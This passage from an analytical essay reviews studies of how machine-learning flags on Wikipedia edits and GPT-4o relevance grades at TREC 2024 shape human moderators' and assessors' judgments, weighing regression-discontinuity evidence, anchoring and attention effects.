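Since edits just below and just above a threshold are about equally likely to be damaging, volunteers should undo about the same share of each. At the "likely damaging" threshold, they undid 15.5% of registered editors' unflagged edits and 44.5% of the flagged ones, so at least one of these rates must be too high or too low. If half of the edits were damaging, the flags mostly helped volunteers catch damage they would have missed, but if only a tenth were, the flags mostly led them to undo good work. The reversal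 rates alone don't show which is closer to the truth.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues examined "controversial reversals", meaning reversals that a third person undid. For unregistered editors, the share of reversals that were controversial fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.08% to 2.81%. The researchers take this as evidence that flags lower the rate of false positives.

However, the flags also increased the total number of reversals. Of 1,000 unflagged edits at that threshold, volunteers would undo 335, and third parties would restore about 10 of those. Of 1,000 flagged edits, volunteers would undo 502, and third parties would restore about 14. If third parties correct the same proportion of mistakes in both groups, the flags made each reversal more likely to be right but also caused more good edits to be undone. Since both groups contain about the same number of harmless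 edits, the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless edits that people undo, would also be higher for flagged edits.

### Attention and verdict

In most of the experiments described earlier, participants had to judge every text, so a label could influence only what they decided. On Wikipedia, a flag can also influence whether anyone looks at the edit. Hill notes that flagged edits are more visible to moderators and also appear more likely to be damaging.

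Regression discontinuity cannot separate the flag's effect on which edits volunteers look at from its effect on how they judge them, because both begin at the threshold. Suppose volunteers look at 20% of registered editors' unflagged edits and undo 23% of those, which gives the 4.6% in the table. The flag could raise the rate to 14.3% by directing attention, if volunteers looked at 62% of flagged edits and still undid 23% of those. It could also do so by changing judgments, if they still looked at only 20% but undid about 72% of those.

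The researchers think attention is the most likely explanation for the fairness result. Moderators already watch unregistered editors, so a flag draws less extra attention to their edits than to those of registered editors. This is plausible, but a flag may also change verdicts less when moderators already suspect unregistered editors. Logs of which edits moderators opened would help separate the two effects, as would an experiment that moved some edits to the top of the list without marking them.

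### The follow-up in 17 language editions

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, applied the same method to about four million edits from 2019 and 2020, drawn from the 17 language editions that had all three levels of flag. Their estimates are much smaller than those of TeBlunthuis and colleagues. The table shows the odds of reversal just above each threshold divided by the odds just below it, calculated from the published figures.

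| Threshold | TeBlunthuis and colleagues | Wang and Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (yellow) | 3.4 | 1.02 |
| Middle (orange) | 2.7 | 1.03 |
| Highest (red) | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Wang and Zhu estimate that, at the highest threshold, a flag raised the chance of reversal by about three percentage points. They found no detectable jump at the thresholds in other features of the edits, such as length and number of links.

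The reason the two studies differ so much is unclear. They covered different language editions and selected edits differently. TeBlunthuis and colleagues sampled up to 5,000 edits of each type, counting reversed and unreversed edits as separate types, then weighted the sample to match the full set of edits. An error in the weights could have affected the size of the jumps.

The large effect at the lowest threshold calls for particular caution for two reasons. By default, the list showed only orange and red marks, so many volunteers would not have seen the yellow ones. Also, the estimated rise in reversals was about 12 points for all editors together, but only about six points for unregistered editors and ten for registered ones. If the mix of editors were the same on both sides of the threshold, the combined rise would have to lie between those two figures. The estimates come from separate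 models and need not match exactly, but unregistered editors may also have been more common just above the threshold, which would exaggerate the flag's effect.

The effects behind Wang and Zhu's averages varied with community size. In the seven smallest editions, the lowest flag multiplied the odds of reversal by about 3.5, but reversals there were so rare that this was an increase of only 2.4 percentage points. The lowest flag made almost no difference in medium and large editions, but the highest flag raised reversals by 3.6 percentage points in large ones. Wang and Zhu suggest that moderators in large communities focus on removing the worst damage quickly, while those in small communities try to check anything that might be harmful.

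The lowest flag had a detectable effect only on articles that few people were actively editing. This fits the idea that flags work partly by directing attention, since people are already watching busier articles.

The fairness result was only partly confirmed. The lowest flag again had a larger effect on registered editors than on unregistered ones, but the other two flags showed no clear difference between the groups. Wang and Zhu also divided the editions by size and found that the lowest flag narrowed the gap in small editions, widened it in medium ones and had no detectable effect on it in large ones.

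### Search assessors with and without a model's grades

Hiding the label from some working reviewers removes the need to separate its effect on attention from its effect on verdicts, because every reviewer must judge the texts they are given. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology came close to this in 2024 during its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which compares search systems. Its assessors grade passages from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (devoted to answering it), and these grades determine each system's score.

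*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways in which assessors graded passages. For 27 queries, they graded them in the usual way. For 29 others, the organisers first removed the passages that GPT-4o had graded 0, and the assessors graded the rest without seeing the model's grades. For another 30, the organisers removed passages in the same way, but grouped the rest and told the assessors, for example, that the model had found every passage in a group highly relevant.

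Comparing the last two arrangements isolates the effect of showing the grades, because the model had filtered the passages in both. The filter itself can affect the results. For a query about cancer rates on the east coast, an assessor working in the usual way gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. GPT-4o graded it 0, so an assessor working with the filter would never have seen it. (The researchers agreed with GPT-4o.)

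Assessors who couldn't see the model's grades rejected about 28% of the remaining passages as unrelated, compared with 24% for those who could. The grades also affected how closely people and the model agreed about which search systems did best on a query. Taking two systems at random, the assessors' grades and the model's would put them in the same order about 81% of the time when the grades were hidden and 86% when they were shown. (These figures are converted from correlations of 0.616 and 0.718, for a score based on each system's top 20 results.)

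Upadhyay and colleagues describe the model's grades as an anchor, but the evidence for an effect is weak. The three arrangements used different queries, and the assessors chose which queries to judge, so the queries may have differed in difficulty. When the researchers recalculated the correlations on random subsets of two-thirds of the queries, the results varied by nearly as much as the difference between the two arrangements.

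Assessors working in the usual way gave a 2 to about 43% of the passages that GPT-4o had given a 3, compared with about 30% when they could see its grades. The difference combines the effect of showing the grades with the effects of the filter and the choice of queries, but it also suggests that assessors were less willing to mark a passage down once they knew the model had rated it highly.

Showing the grades made no obvious difference to the ranking of the 77 sets of search results. The assessors' grades and the model's, averaged over about 30 queries, put roughly 94% of pairs of sets in the same order under all three arrangements. Changes to individual grades had little effect on the average, partly because people and the model already agreed closely about which systems were better. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o's grades could replace human ones for ranking systems, and that asking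 people to correct them brings no obvious benefit.

*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) argues against that conclusion, on the grounds that using a language model to grade passages is no different in kind from using one to rank them. A search system built on the grading model could then score well because the same model produced both the rankings and the grades. If people only correct the model's grades, the system may keep part of this advantage, as the parsers did in the experiment by Berzak and colleagues.

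Upadhyay and colleagues also had only one assessor per query, so they could not compare disagreement between people and the model with the usual disagreement between two people. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a companion study of the same conference, added an independent judge to examine disagreements between its assessors and GPT-4o. The assessors rated on a three-level scale how well the cited documents supported an AI-written answer. Their labels matched GPT-4o's in 56% of cases when they worked from scratch and 72% when they edited its labels. The independent judge agreed more closely with GPT-4o than with the original assessor. Some of the 16-point rise may therefore have come from people correcting their own mistakes, although the match rates don't show how much.
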